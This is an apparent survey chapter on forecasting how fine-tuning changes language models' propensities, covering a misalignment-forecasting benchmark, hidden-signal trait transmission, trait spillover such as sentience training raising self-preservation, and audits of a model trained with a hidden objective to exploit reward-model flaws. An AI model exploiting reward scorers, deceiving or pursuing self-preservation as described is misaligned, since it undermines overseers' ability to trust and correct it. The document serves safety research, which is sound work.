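*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions. Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 training datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will noticeably increase the failure mode.

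Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one kind of bad behaviour in one field, written so that safety monitors would not flag them. Six contain questions with accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 datasets come from two real collections of training conversations, and most of these 16 have bad examples mixed in at 10, 25 or 50 per cent.

To measure each training run's effects, the researchers gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode and sampled 20 answers to each. In one question about flattery, a user wants to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer tells him that his instinct is spot on. The researchers counted a failure mode as emerging only if the model chose the bad answers significantly more often than before the training, and if the increase was larger than harmless training would explain.

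Their main score is the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen case in which the failure mode emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting half. For example, if two failures emerged, with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.3, and two did not, with forecasts of 0.4 and 0.1, the forecaster put three of the four pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

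The test covered the five most capable of the 17 models, on datasets that the researchers had also held back:

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model predicting its own change | 0.448 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained on outcomes for other models | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
| The same four signals, combined by a fitted formula | 0.801 |

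The leading models did little better than guessing, even though each had read 100 of the training examples. On a test set with equal numbers of each outcome, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent. The models that predicted their own change did worse, but Chen and colleagues note that these models were weaker than the other forecasters. Their low score may therefore reflect the task's difficulty rather than a special lack of self-knowledge.

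The best method starts with four numbers available before training. A developer might use it to predict whether training on flattering business advice will make a model more deceptive.

- The base rate is how often deception increased in earlier training runs on other models and datasets. Some failure modes emerge far more readily than others.
- The corruption score comes from an AI auditor, which samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. A second AI reader then rates how coherently and deliberately those patterns push towards deception.
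- The breadth score is the highest corruption score that the dataset gets for any failure mode. A dataset that pushes hard towards flattery would get a high breadth score even if nothing in it were deceptive.
- The susceptibility score is how often the model already chooses the deceptive answers before the new training.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

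where *x* is a constant plus a weighted sum of the four numbers. The researchers fitted the weights to the outcomes for the 12 weaker models.

The formula relies almost entirely on the breadth score, which also correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged from a dataset. The forecaster's main rule is therefore roughly that data that clearly teaches one vice will probably encourage others. Susceptibility, the number that comes from the model itself, was a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.410 when used alone.

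An AUROC of 0.801 is well above chance, but a developer who acted on these forecasts would still make many mistakes. The method was right 69.7 per cent of the time when both outcomes were equally common, but only about 22 per cent of cases in the original test set were failures. If its error rate is the same for both outcomes, it will correctly flag about 153 failures in 1,000 such cases and raise about 236 false alarms.

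The results are similar when the probabilities are scored by their squared error, where lower is better. Predicting the overall failure rate of 22 per cent for every case would score 0.172. The fitted formula scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers but no formula, scored 0.206. It ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did but estimated the probability of failure less accurately.

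Chen and colleagues also tried using the signals to clean training data. They took 1,000 real conversations, removed the examples that the method flagged, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. Training on the cleaned data increased misalignment on the multiple-choice test less than training on the full data did. In long conversations with an AI auditor, GPT-4.1 misbehaved slightly less after training on the cleaned data than on the full data, but the error bars overlapped. Choosing the right answer from four options is also a different task from behaving well without a list of options. The method may therefore forecast test answers more accurately than conduct.

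The results come only from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Nobody has yet tested the method on reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to train agents.

### When the data looks harmless

A forecaster that reads the data can only use what is visible there. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows how little that may be. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then used it to generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

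Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to detect such effects without reading the data for meaning. They used activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They ran the training examples through the untrained model, averaged the activations at the last token to get a vector *h*, and then asked the model test questions while changing its activations *a* to

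*a* + *ch*

where *c* sets the strength of the change. The idea is that adding the average imprint of the data imitates the effect of training on it. On one graphics chip, the method took between a tenth and roughly a quarter of the time that fine-tuning took.

They tested it on datasets designed to give a model a favourite animal, leader or place. People and language models had screened the examples to remove anything obviously connected with the favourite. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, named each favourite:

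| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predicted direction is right in three of four cases. The predicted size is about right for pandas and the United Kingdom but far too small for Reagan. A developer who saw the Reagan prediction would expect a mild preference, but the trained model named Reagan almost every time.

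The method's most instructive failure is New York. Training on ordinary data, with no hidden favourite, cut the model's preference for the city from 75.8 to 0.8 per cent. Nearly any training would apparently have eliminated this preference, and the New York data may have preserved a little of it. The method predicted the effect of the data's content but missed the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Wang and colleagues also chose *c* with some hindsight, trying strengths from 0 to 8 and reporting the best result. In one test, training on harmless instructions raised the actual rate of unsafe answers from 40.75 to 44.85 per cent. The predicted rate was 46.9 per cent with *c* at 1, 52.1 per cent at 2 and 1.1 per cent at 3, a strength at which the model produces nonsense. They reported the 52.1 per cent figure, which made the predicted rise almost three times the actual one. A developer forecasting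 the effect of a new dataset would have to choose *c* without knowing which value would work.

### How one trait spills over into others

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied side effects more systematically. They chose 24 traits, including narcissism, power-seeking, cooperation, flattery and claiming to be sentient. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured how the other 23 changed. They used three open models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before it was trained as an assistant, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

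They strengthened traits in four ways. They used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the model to show the trait. For in-context learning, they put eight example answers in the prompt instead. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate 50 such answers. For GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, they had the model write several answers to each question, used a judge to score how strongly each showed the trait, and made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

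The same judge, another language model, scored each answer for each trait from 0 to 100. To measure spillover, Hunter and colleagues first stretched the ends of this scale, where scores bunch together. A score *s* becomes

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)), with *q* = (*s* + 0.5) / 101

On this scale, going from 90 to 100 counts for nearly eight times as much as going from 50 to 60. They averaged the result over all the test questions for trait *B* and divided it by the standard deviation of such values for that trait. Call the outcome *z*_*B*. The spillover from trait *A* to trait *B* is then

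*S*(*A* → *B*) = *z*_*B*(after strengthening *A*) − *z*_*B*(before)

A spillover of 1 means trait *B* rose by one standard deviation even though nobody was trying to change it. Spillovers were typically about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait, but some were large and unwelcome. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 on average. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised models' willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84 and also made them more punitive.

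Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of predicting the spillovers from supervised fine-tuning. They scored each by its rank correlation with the measured spillovers:

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait, on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
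| GRPO for the same trait, on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, at its best | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning for no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| What Qwen3.5-9B predicted about itself | 0.23 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so another model's results account for about half of the variation in the ranking, and Claude's best forecasts account for about an eighth. The most successful predictor requires no theory of motivation, only doing the same thing to a similar system and observing the result.

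The 0.71 may still overstate how well the method works. Two of the three models are versions of the same model, so they share most of their training. All three also learned from the same example answers, and an answer written to show one trait usually shows slight signs of others. The models may agree partly because they all picked up these extra traits. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the examples from those of the models, and they ran each training only once.

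The third row of the table shows how much of the change was unrelated to the trained trait. To predict how training for narcissism affects flattery, for example, this method averages the effects on flattery of training for every other trait. It uses no data from narcissism training and still reaches 0.58. Hunter and colleagues call this common effect drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version, which suggests that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the training that turned the model into an assistant. Qwen3-14B's lost preference for New York may be a similar case.

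The forecasts are more useful because a developer who knows that fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's concern for its users can check for that every time. They are also less impressive, because part of their success comes from knowing what fine-tuning usually does rather than from understanding how one disposition leads to another.

Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions and test questions for each trait, but it made its forecasts without seeing any results. In some conditions, the researchers gave it a hypothesis about generalisation to work from: that training mostly teaches style, that training shifts the assistant's persona, or that models resemble people. In two others, it could use its intuition or any method it liked. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no hypothesis clearly improved on forecasting without one. If researchers had a good theory of how dispositions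 generalise, it should have improved these forecasts.

Predicting from human psychology worked about as well as most of Claude's other approaches. For example, honest and humble people tend to be less narcissistic, and training models for honesty and humility did make them less narcissistic. But training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Models trained to cooperate became less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what human psychology predicted. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model points in the right direction but leaves a lot unexplained.

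Asking the models about themselves worked no better. Each model predicted whether training for one trait would raise, lower or not change another, and was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for Claude. The correlations for the other two models were 0.25 and 0.24. Together with the below-chance self-forecasts in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, this suggests that current models have little useful insight into how training would change them, at least when simply asked. All the models in both tests were well behind the leading systems of 2026, which might do better.

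In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) had more success with a narrower question. They trained a copy of a model to read a single piece of the original's reasoning and predict how likely the original was to give the same answer again. The copy predicted this more accurately than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same text. But the method needs the finished model and hundreds or thousands of its answers, so developers can't use it to spot problems before training.

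### Why imitation and reward have different side effects

Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO can both produce the same intended trait, such as narcissism, but their side effects differ, with a correlation of only 0.42. GRPO's side effects on other models best predicted its side effects on a given model, with a correlation of 0.63.

Hunter and colleagues did not test the cause of the difference, but the two methods suggest an explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies complete answers, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, so it can pick up their other features along with the trait, such as their tone, caution and moral assumptions. With GRPO, the model learns from its own answers, so it does not pick up another author's habits. It learns whatever raises the judge's score, which may have side effects of a different kind.

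An earlier version of the experiment gives this explanation some support. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B on answers that three other models had written without being told to show any trait. Llama's character tended to shift towards that of the model that had written the answers. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for gpt-4.1-mini. For Nemotron it was 0.38, which is no better than chance, so a model does not always take on the character of the model it imitates.

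If two traits are linked inside a model, strengthening either one should strengthen the other by a similar amount. This rule predicted the side effects of GRPO fairly well (a correlation of 0.56), but those of supervised fine-tuning much less well (0.18). We would expect this difference if imitating answers adds side effects specific to those answers. For example, answers written to show spitefulness might also contain careless reasoning, while answers written to show careless reasoning need not be spiteful. But the methods also differed in the amount of training, which could explain some of the gap.

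A forecaster who knows only that a model has become more cooperative can't predict what else has changed. Two models could score the same on cooperation but differ elsewhere because they learned it in different ways, much as Jose and Stastny's models differed after learning the same tricks.

### Predicting which values go together

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about the values developers want their models to have. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing Claude's intended character. They fine-tuned four open base models on one value at a time, either by imitation or by training them to prefer the better of two answers. They then tested what else had changed, using more than 11,000 situations in which two values recommend different actions.

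Suppose a model acts on a given value in a fraction *a* of the situations that involve it, and in a fraction *a′* after training on some other value. Liu and colleagues define the effect as

*G* = (*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if *a′* ≥ *a*, and *G* = (*a′* − *a*) / *a* otherwise

If training a model to be kind raises the share of cases in which it acts honestly from 60 to 70 per cent, *G* is 0.25, because the training has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. If the share falls to 45 per cent, *G* is −0.25.

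The simplest way to predict these effects is to assume that values with similar written descriptions go together. This hardly worked, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Liu and colleagues did much better by comparing what happens inside a model. For each value, they had the base model write answers that followed the value and answers that went against it, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. The result is a vector, or long list of numbers, and two values count as similar if their vectors point in similar directions.

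The best activation-based methods, which need no training on the values themselves, reached a correlation of 0.45. Liu and colleagues put the maximum for this kind of prediction at 0.89, so the methods achieved about half of what is possible. The maximum is below 1 because the predictions rely on similarity, which is the same in both directions, while the effects of training differ by direction.

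Different models also arranged the values in much the same way. The full tables of similarities from different models and training methods had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another. This may help explain why other models' results were the best guide to spillover in Hunter and colleagues' experiments. If models trained on similar text learn similar connections between values, changing the same value should have similar consequences in each.

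The similarities also helped predict whether a model would return to its trained values after being made to contradict them, though Liu and colleagues had not designed them for this. They trained one model separately on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted text that went against those values into its responses. Models trained on sets whose vectors pointed in similar directions recovered more often, with a correlation of 0.43. For similarity between the written descriptions, the correlation was only 0.12, which could easily be chance.

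### From weaker models to stronger ones

These studies are evidence against the claim that nobody can predict a heuristic system's motivation. In each, some method beat guessing, and in the best cases it did so for models or data not used to fit it. But most of the success comes from analogy. Chen and colleagues fitted their formula to the outcomes of other training runs, and Hunter and colleagues' best predictor is what happened to other models. Whether such predictions would help with the systems that pessimists worry about depends on how well the analogy holds as models become more capable.

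Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by fitting their formula to 12 weaker models and applying it to five stronger ones. Its AUROC was about the same as when they divided the models at random, so the increase in capability did not noticeably worsen its predictions. But the increase was modest. The strongest models tested included GPT-4.1, which was well behind the leading systems by the time the paper appeared.

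Emergent misalignment shows how a larger step could go wrong. It hardly appeared in the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested, so a forecaster who had seen only those models would have expected almost nothing from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. None of these studies forecast a propensity as well as OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller models. The propensity forecasts are mostly about which effects will be larger than others, and when Wang and colleagues predicted actual rates, they were sometimes wrong by a factor of four or more.

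The forecasts also concern propensities, not goals. Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because they describe it as diffuse harmful behaviour that is not directed at any goal. A model that recommends violence in one answer and praises dictators in the next may not be pursuing any goal. Someone who correctly predicts that a model will choose more deceptive answers has not predicted what it would use deception to achieve, or whether it would keep trying after someone blocked its first attempt. The test situations were also mild compared with those in the pessimists' argument. Most were short questions, and none gave a model abilities or opportunities that its developers had never seen.

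Another limit is that someone has to name the failure mode first. In early 2025, a forecaster's list of likely problems might not have included a model praising Nazis after being trained on insecure code. Chen and colleagues suggest testing for this by hiding some failure modes while fitting the forecaster, then checking whether it still warns that a dataset will cause some kind of trouble. Their breadth score might suit this task because it measures a general push towards misbehaviour, but they have not yet run the experiment.

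## Predicting from the design or the inner workings

The pessimistic argument is about what people can learn from a record of performance. Forecasts made from training data also relied mostly on such records, taken from other models. Developers can get other evidence by building a system from principled algorithms, so that they know where its goal is in the design, or by reading the weights of a trained network and trying to work out what they will do.

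### Diamonds and a computer the size of Jupiter

Shannon's chess program can tell whether a king is in checkmate because the programmer decided how to store the board and wrote a rule that refers to it. Soares argued in *MIRI’s Approach* that nobody knew how to do the same for an equally simple goal in the real world. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet, robotic factories and laboratories. Its programmer wants the universe to contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program has to do three things:

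- Build a model of the world from its observations.
- Use the model to predict what would happen under various plans.
- Rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain, and carry out a plan that leads to a high-ranking one.

Soares's brute-force search through hypotheses worked for the box that printed scores, but that doesn't show that unlimited computing power makes building the model easy. The box's score was one of the observations, so the planner only needed the score each hypothesis predicted, regardless of how the hypothesis produced it.

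No observation shows how much diamond the universe contains, so to rank the futures, the planner has to look inside each hypothesis and count the right kind of carbon atoms. But a hypothesis found by brute force is just an unlabelled program that outputs the right observations, and two programs that predict the same observations may represent the world in completely different ways. The programmer can't write the counting rule in advance without knowing what it will have to count. Attaching a diamond detector and maximising its reading would only bring back the problem of the breakable box, since the best plan would probably be to tamper with the detector.

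Even if the programmer found the carbon atoms in the current best hypothesis, the program might, as the evidence improves, adopt a hypothesis that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons, and later one that contains only quantum fields. The counting rule would have to find diamond again in each new hypothesis. A jeweller who learns quantum mechanics can still recognise a diamond. Soares suggested that people start with middle-sized things such as rocks and add deeper levels as they learn, but he didn't know how to turn that into an algorithm.

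The diamond program's goal obviously belongs in the rule that ranks futures, but nobody knows what to write there. Language models can describe the bonds in a diamond, so they presumably contain something like the concept of diamond, but their design has no known place for a goal.

### Would the theory fit real systems?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy's lead on technical AI safety gave MIRI's theory about a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping, although he accepted that the existing formal theories of reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes in an advanced system would be catastrophic. He thought there was perhaps a 25 per cent chance that MIRI's theory would apply to early advanced systems. He gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping if researchers did little other work on alignment, then halved that estimate because he expected other work to make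 most of the theory unnecessary.

His main doubt was that the theory might describe a network correctly without helping anyone understand how it works or how it might fail. For example, a network that learns to predict its inputs might be a rough approximation to the ideal reasoner, which weighs every possible program by its simplicity. The approximation might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. He took the theory's lack of support among AI researchers as further evidence against it, but admitted that MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was good, had also won few advocates among professional philosophers.

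Soares never expected anyone to run the ideal algorithms. He compared them to probability theory, which engineers use to find faulty assumptions even though nobody builds a perfect reasoner. He also denied that every small bug would be fatal, and thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work. He worried more about early choices that are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language marked the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and the decision was still causing security holes decades later.

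The funder preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Ordinary training rewards good results, whatever method the search finds to produce them. If people judged the reasoning instead, a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that they had endorsed. He also borrowed an argument from Christiano that even a system with a vague understanding of people could predict that they would not approve of its killing them. A system that was roughly right would ask its users what they wanted and avoid manipulating them, which would bring it closer to being exactly right. He was about 75 per cent confident that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's.

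This gives more protection when the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose a harmful plan needs five bad steps, and reviewers miss a bad step 20 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, reviewers miss all five steps in about one in 3,000 plans. But if all five steps follow from one false premise, reviewers miss them all whenever they miss that premise, which happens in one in five plans.

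If a system's written reasoning produces its actions, a reader can often foresee what it will do in a new situation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, so a reviewer reading along could have stopped them. But training on approval also rewards a system that writes whatever reviewers like to read while something else determines its actions. Its record of approved reasoning would fit both explanations, as the parcel robot's deliveries did.

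### Estimates from arguments

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants a principled way to predict what messy networks will do. Much of its work concerns a hypothetical algorithm it calls a heuristic estimator. "Heuristic" here refers to reasoning that produces a numerical estimate without a proof.

A heuristic estimator takes two inputs. The first is a precisely defined quantity *Y*, such as a network's average score over a specified range of situations, which may take far too much computation to calculate exactly. The second is a set of arguments Π about how the quantity comes about, which for a network might describe patterns in its weights. The estimator outputs a single number, *G*(*Y* | Π), which is the best guess at *Y* given those arguments.

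ARC illustrates this with square roots. Let *Y* be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no roots calculated, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for *Y* is 90. An argument that includes a calculation of √101 shows that its sixth digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second argument shows that the digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. With all twenty arguments, the estimator would give the exact answer.

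An estimator resembles a program that checks mathematical proofs, because it evaluates the arguments it receives rather than finding its own. But the arguments don't have to be conclusive, so a short one may be enough when a proof about a large network would be infeasible. People don't have to understand the arguments either, unlike in most research on the inner workings of networks.

To say what makes an estimator reasonable, ARC starts from the principle that it should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that its estimate was too low, it should already have raised it. For a set of arguments Π′ that forms part of a larger set Π, this suggests the rule

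*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′)

Once the digit for √101 is known, the expected value of the estimator's next estimate is 90.5, the same as its present estimate. The next estimate is in fact 90, but the information available beforehand gave no reason to expect a fall rather than a rise.

The rule was too easy to satisfy, because an estimator could predict its own later estimate by repeating its present one and still be very bad at estimating everything else. ARC then tried requiring the errors to average zero over a specified range of problems and to be uncorrelated with the simpler estimates that the estimator combines. Linear regression, the standard way of combining predictors, meets this requirement. But ARC proved that even on a simple problem about normally distributed quantities, calculating the regression weights exactly can be as hard as problems that most computer scientists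 believe no fast algorithm can solve. On another problem, regression sometimes gave a negative estimate for a quantity that can't be negative. ARC abandoned this version too and left open how to state the principle.

### Outputs too rare to sample

A good estimator would be most useful for disasters too rare to show up in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate the probability of rare events with far fewer runs than sampling requires.

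The experiments used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The targets for each kind were 256 tokens that the model ranked first between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. These rates came from running each model about 4.3 billion times per kind of input. The methods under test could run the model only 65,536 times, so a given token would usually never come up in plain sampling.

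In a group of methods called importance sampling, testers search for inputs that make the rare output likely, test them more often than they occur in use, and correct the estimate for the difference. If an input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in use and *q*(*x*) in testing, each occurrence of the output counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of an occurrence. Suppose one parcel in a million has a torn label, and a tester tears the labels on half of the test parcels. Each failure on a torn label then counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, of a failure. If the robot fails in 30 per cent of all the tests, always on torn labels, its estimated failure rate in use is six in ten million.

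Another method runs the model on ordinary inputs, without searching for the rare token, and records its activations just before the output. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and the method counts how many would produce the rare token. It assumes the two parts are independent, although uncorrelated parts may not be.

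Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best and the recombination method also beat plain sampling. They were still interested in methods that don't have to find an example. Some programs scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the output's probability by treating the scrambling as random. Similarly, a network might misbehave only on a trigger that no tester could find.

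In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) question how far that ranking would hold in practice. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, might be the last of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with a population of plausible activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes altered copies of them and repeats. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates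 counted much more heavily, recombination did better because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer worried about catastrophe might prefer that bias, but it could be a drawback for anyone who had to investigate every alarm.

Both studies used tiny models and inputs made of unrelated tokens, and both defined the rare event as a single token, which a developer could block. The disasters people worry about would probably involve long series of actions. Even the true rates in the benchmark are uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu add that some of the activations their method finds may not correspond to any possible text.

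### Prediction without samples

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, came closer to ARC's original aim. They studied simple layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method starts with a description of the whole input distribution and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. The description consists of averages, variances, correlations and further numbers that measure departures from a bell curve.

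For networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the best versions were roughly 10 to 100 times more efficient than sampling. With two hidden layers, they were about 1,000 times more efficient, but with eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method did particularly well on rare events. For any event rarer than one in 5,695, a developer who can draw only 5,695 samples would do better to guess a probability of zero than to estimate it from the samples. With about the same amount of computation, the method kept its relative error below 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer, at about one in 570,000.

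This is evidence that the weights can reveal what a test of reasonable size would miss. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no goal to find. Wu and colleagues don't expect the method to work well once training has given the weights structure.

In a personal account, an ARC researcher says the group hopes to go further by watching a network during training, recording each new structure as it forms and giving this information to the estimator. The estimator would then calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would train the network to lower it. The group wants to watch the training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its behaviour. If a network's weights were like that, reading them after training would not help.

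The estimator would also have to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The ARC researcher's example is the share of whole numbers up to about a billion that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 do. A sampler would put the share at 60 per cent. A mechanistic estimator might start by presuming that odd and even counts are equally common and that checking one number gives no information about the next. The 100 checks would then settle only those 100 numbers, and the estimate would stay almost exactly at 50 per cent, which is very close to the truth. Similarly, a hundred honest answers from a language model would not by themselves raise the estimate of its honesty elsewhere, because the estimator would need a reason from inside the model.

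Much of the plan is not yet worked out. The researcher writes that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into useful advice. He is even less sure about a proposed tool for detecting when a model does well for the wrong reasons, and says he can't begin to explain how it would work. An example of such a model is a financial assistant that earns good returns by laundering money, undetected by the scorer. The plan also needs a definition of "catastrophe" precise enough to use in a calculation, and he considers writing that definition the most neglected part of the agenda.

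Even a perfect estimator of this kind would predict how often a specified event occurs, not directly what a system aims at. In principle, a developer could use its estimates to test whether a system aims at a particular outcome, but they would have to think of that outcome first. They could then suppose that something blocks the usual route to the outcome, estimate how likely the outcome still is, and repeat this for many obstacles. If the outcome stayed likely, the system would be steering towards it.

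### Searching a network for its goal

Other researchers have looked for goals in networks more directly. In 2023 Alexander Turner, who had worked on the theorems about power-seeking, and several colleagues examined the inside of one of the maze networks that tended to steer the mouse to the top right corner instead of the cheese. They found eleven channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these numbers, they could partly redirect the mouse to places without cheese. When they subtracted the change that the cheese caused in the network's activations, the mouse behaved much as if the cheese weren't there.

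These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, because they show that the numbers affect where the network goes. Turner and his colleagues concluded that the network had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued. But they already knew from its training and behaviour that cheese and the corner were the main candidates, and finding where a network keeps a suspected goal is easier than discovering one that nobody had thought of.

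Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic tested the harder task in an exercise published in March 2025. They gave a language model a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others without ever having been rewarded for doing so. Its objective was roughly to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

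Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

This is the clearest success so far in finding a model's goal by looking beyond its ordinary behaviour, but it does not show how much looking inside the model helped. The successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can often label. They could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. If a goal developed by accident during training, there might be no such documents.

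Later work has replaced the human teams with AI agents. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that a single agent, working without the training data, found the root cause of the same model's behaviour in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. In early 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, 56 models trained to have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Their investigating agent did best with tools that only sent the models varied prompts. Tools for inspecting the models' internals sometimes helped, but some that did well when tested alone were of little use to the agent. In all of these exercises researchers had deliberately planted what the investigators were looking for, so the success rates may not carry over to goals that nobody intended.

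### Reconstructing a model's priorities

In 2026 another group of researchers proposed a science of model intentions, which would combine evidence from behaviour, experiments and a network's inner workings. They distinguish a model's intention, which is what it pursues in one episode, from the more lasting structure behind it. That structure includes drives towards certain actions or outcomes, standards for what counts as good, and priorities that resolve conflicts between them.

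Their most concrete suggestion is "inverse constitution learning". Some developers write a constitution, a document that sets out the values they want a model to have and which of those values take priority. Inverse constitution learning would infer the constitution a finished model in effect follows from its behaviour, explanations and activations. The proposal describes this as a counterpart to inverse reinforcement learning, but it looks for an order of priorities instead of a single reward function.

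Suppose a model helps with an ordinary request until the risk of harm reaches 2 per cent, and with a request where the user's need is five times as great until the risk reaches 10 per cent. This suggests that it weighs need against risk. If so, it should help until the risk reaches 6 per cent when the need is three times as great. If it had refused at 2 per cent however great the need, avoiding harm would seem to be a fixed limit that overrides helpfulness. A further experiment could disprove either hypothesis.

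Such experiments would still have the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A model that refuses too early may give great weight to avoiding harm or may overestimate the risk, and its refusals fit both explanations. Internal evidence might help if researchers could find the model's estimate of the risk and change it, as Turner's group did with the location of the cheese. According to the proposal, existing models of how AI systems trade off their values don't yet use such evidence.

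A deeper objection is that a model's motives may have no short description in words. The proposal raises this objection and compares the task to describing an author's style. A critic can list the author's favourite words and sentence patterns but will struggle to explain how they work together, and any summary leaves something out. A model's flattery might likewise come from an interaction between seeking approval, following instructions and being unsure of the answer. The researchers suspect that an accurate account would have to use features learned from the network, with words only as notes. A researcher who investigates the motives behind particular cases of misbehaviour added that maps of a model's motives quickly become messy, and recommended keeping to narrower questions.

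A description that nobody could read might still give correct predictions, and ARC's arguments don't have to be understandable either. But developers could only use it to predict behaviour in one situation at a time. Someone who knows that a robot sorts by colour can work out how a new supplier's labels will affect its sorting, but with an unreadable description he would have to think of the new supplier before he could get a prediction.
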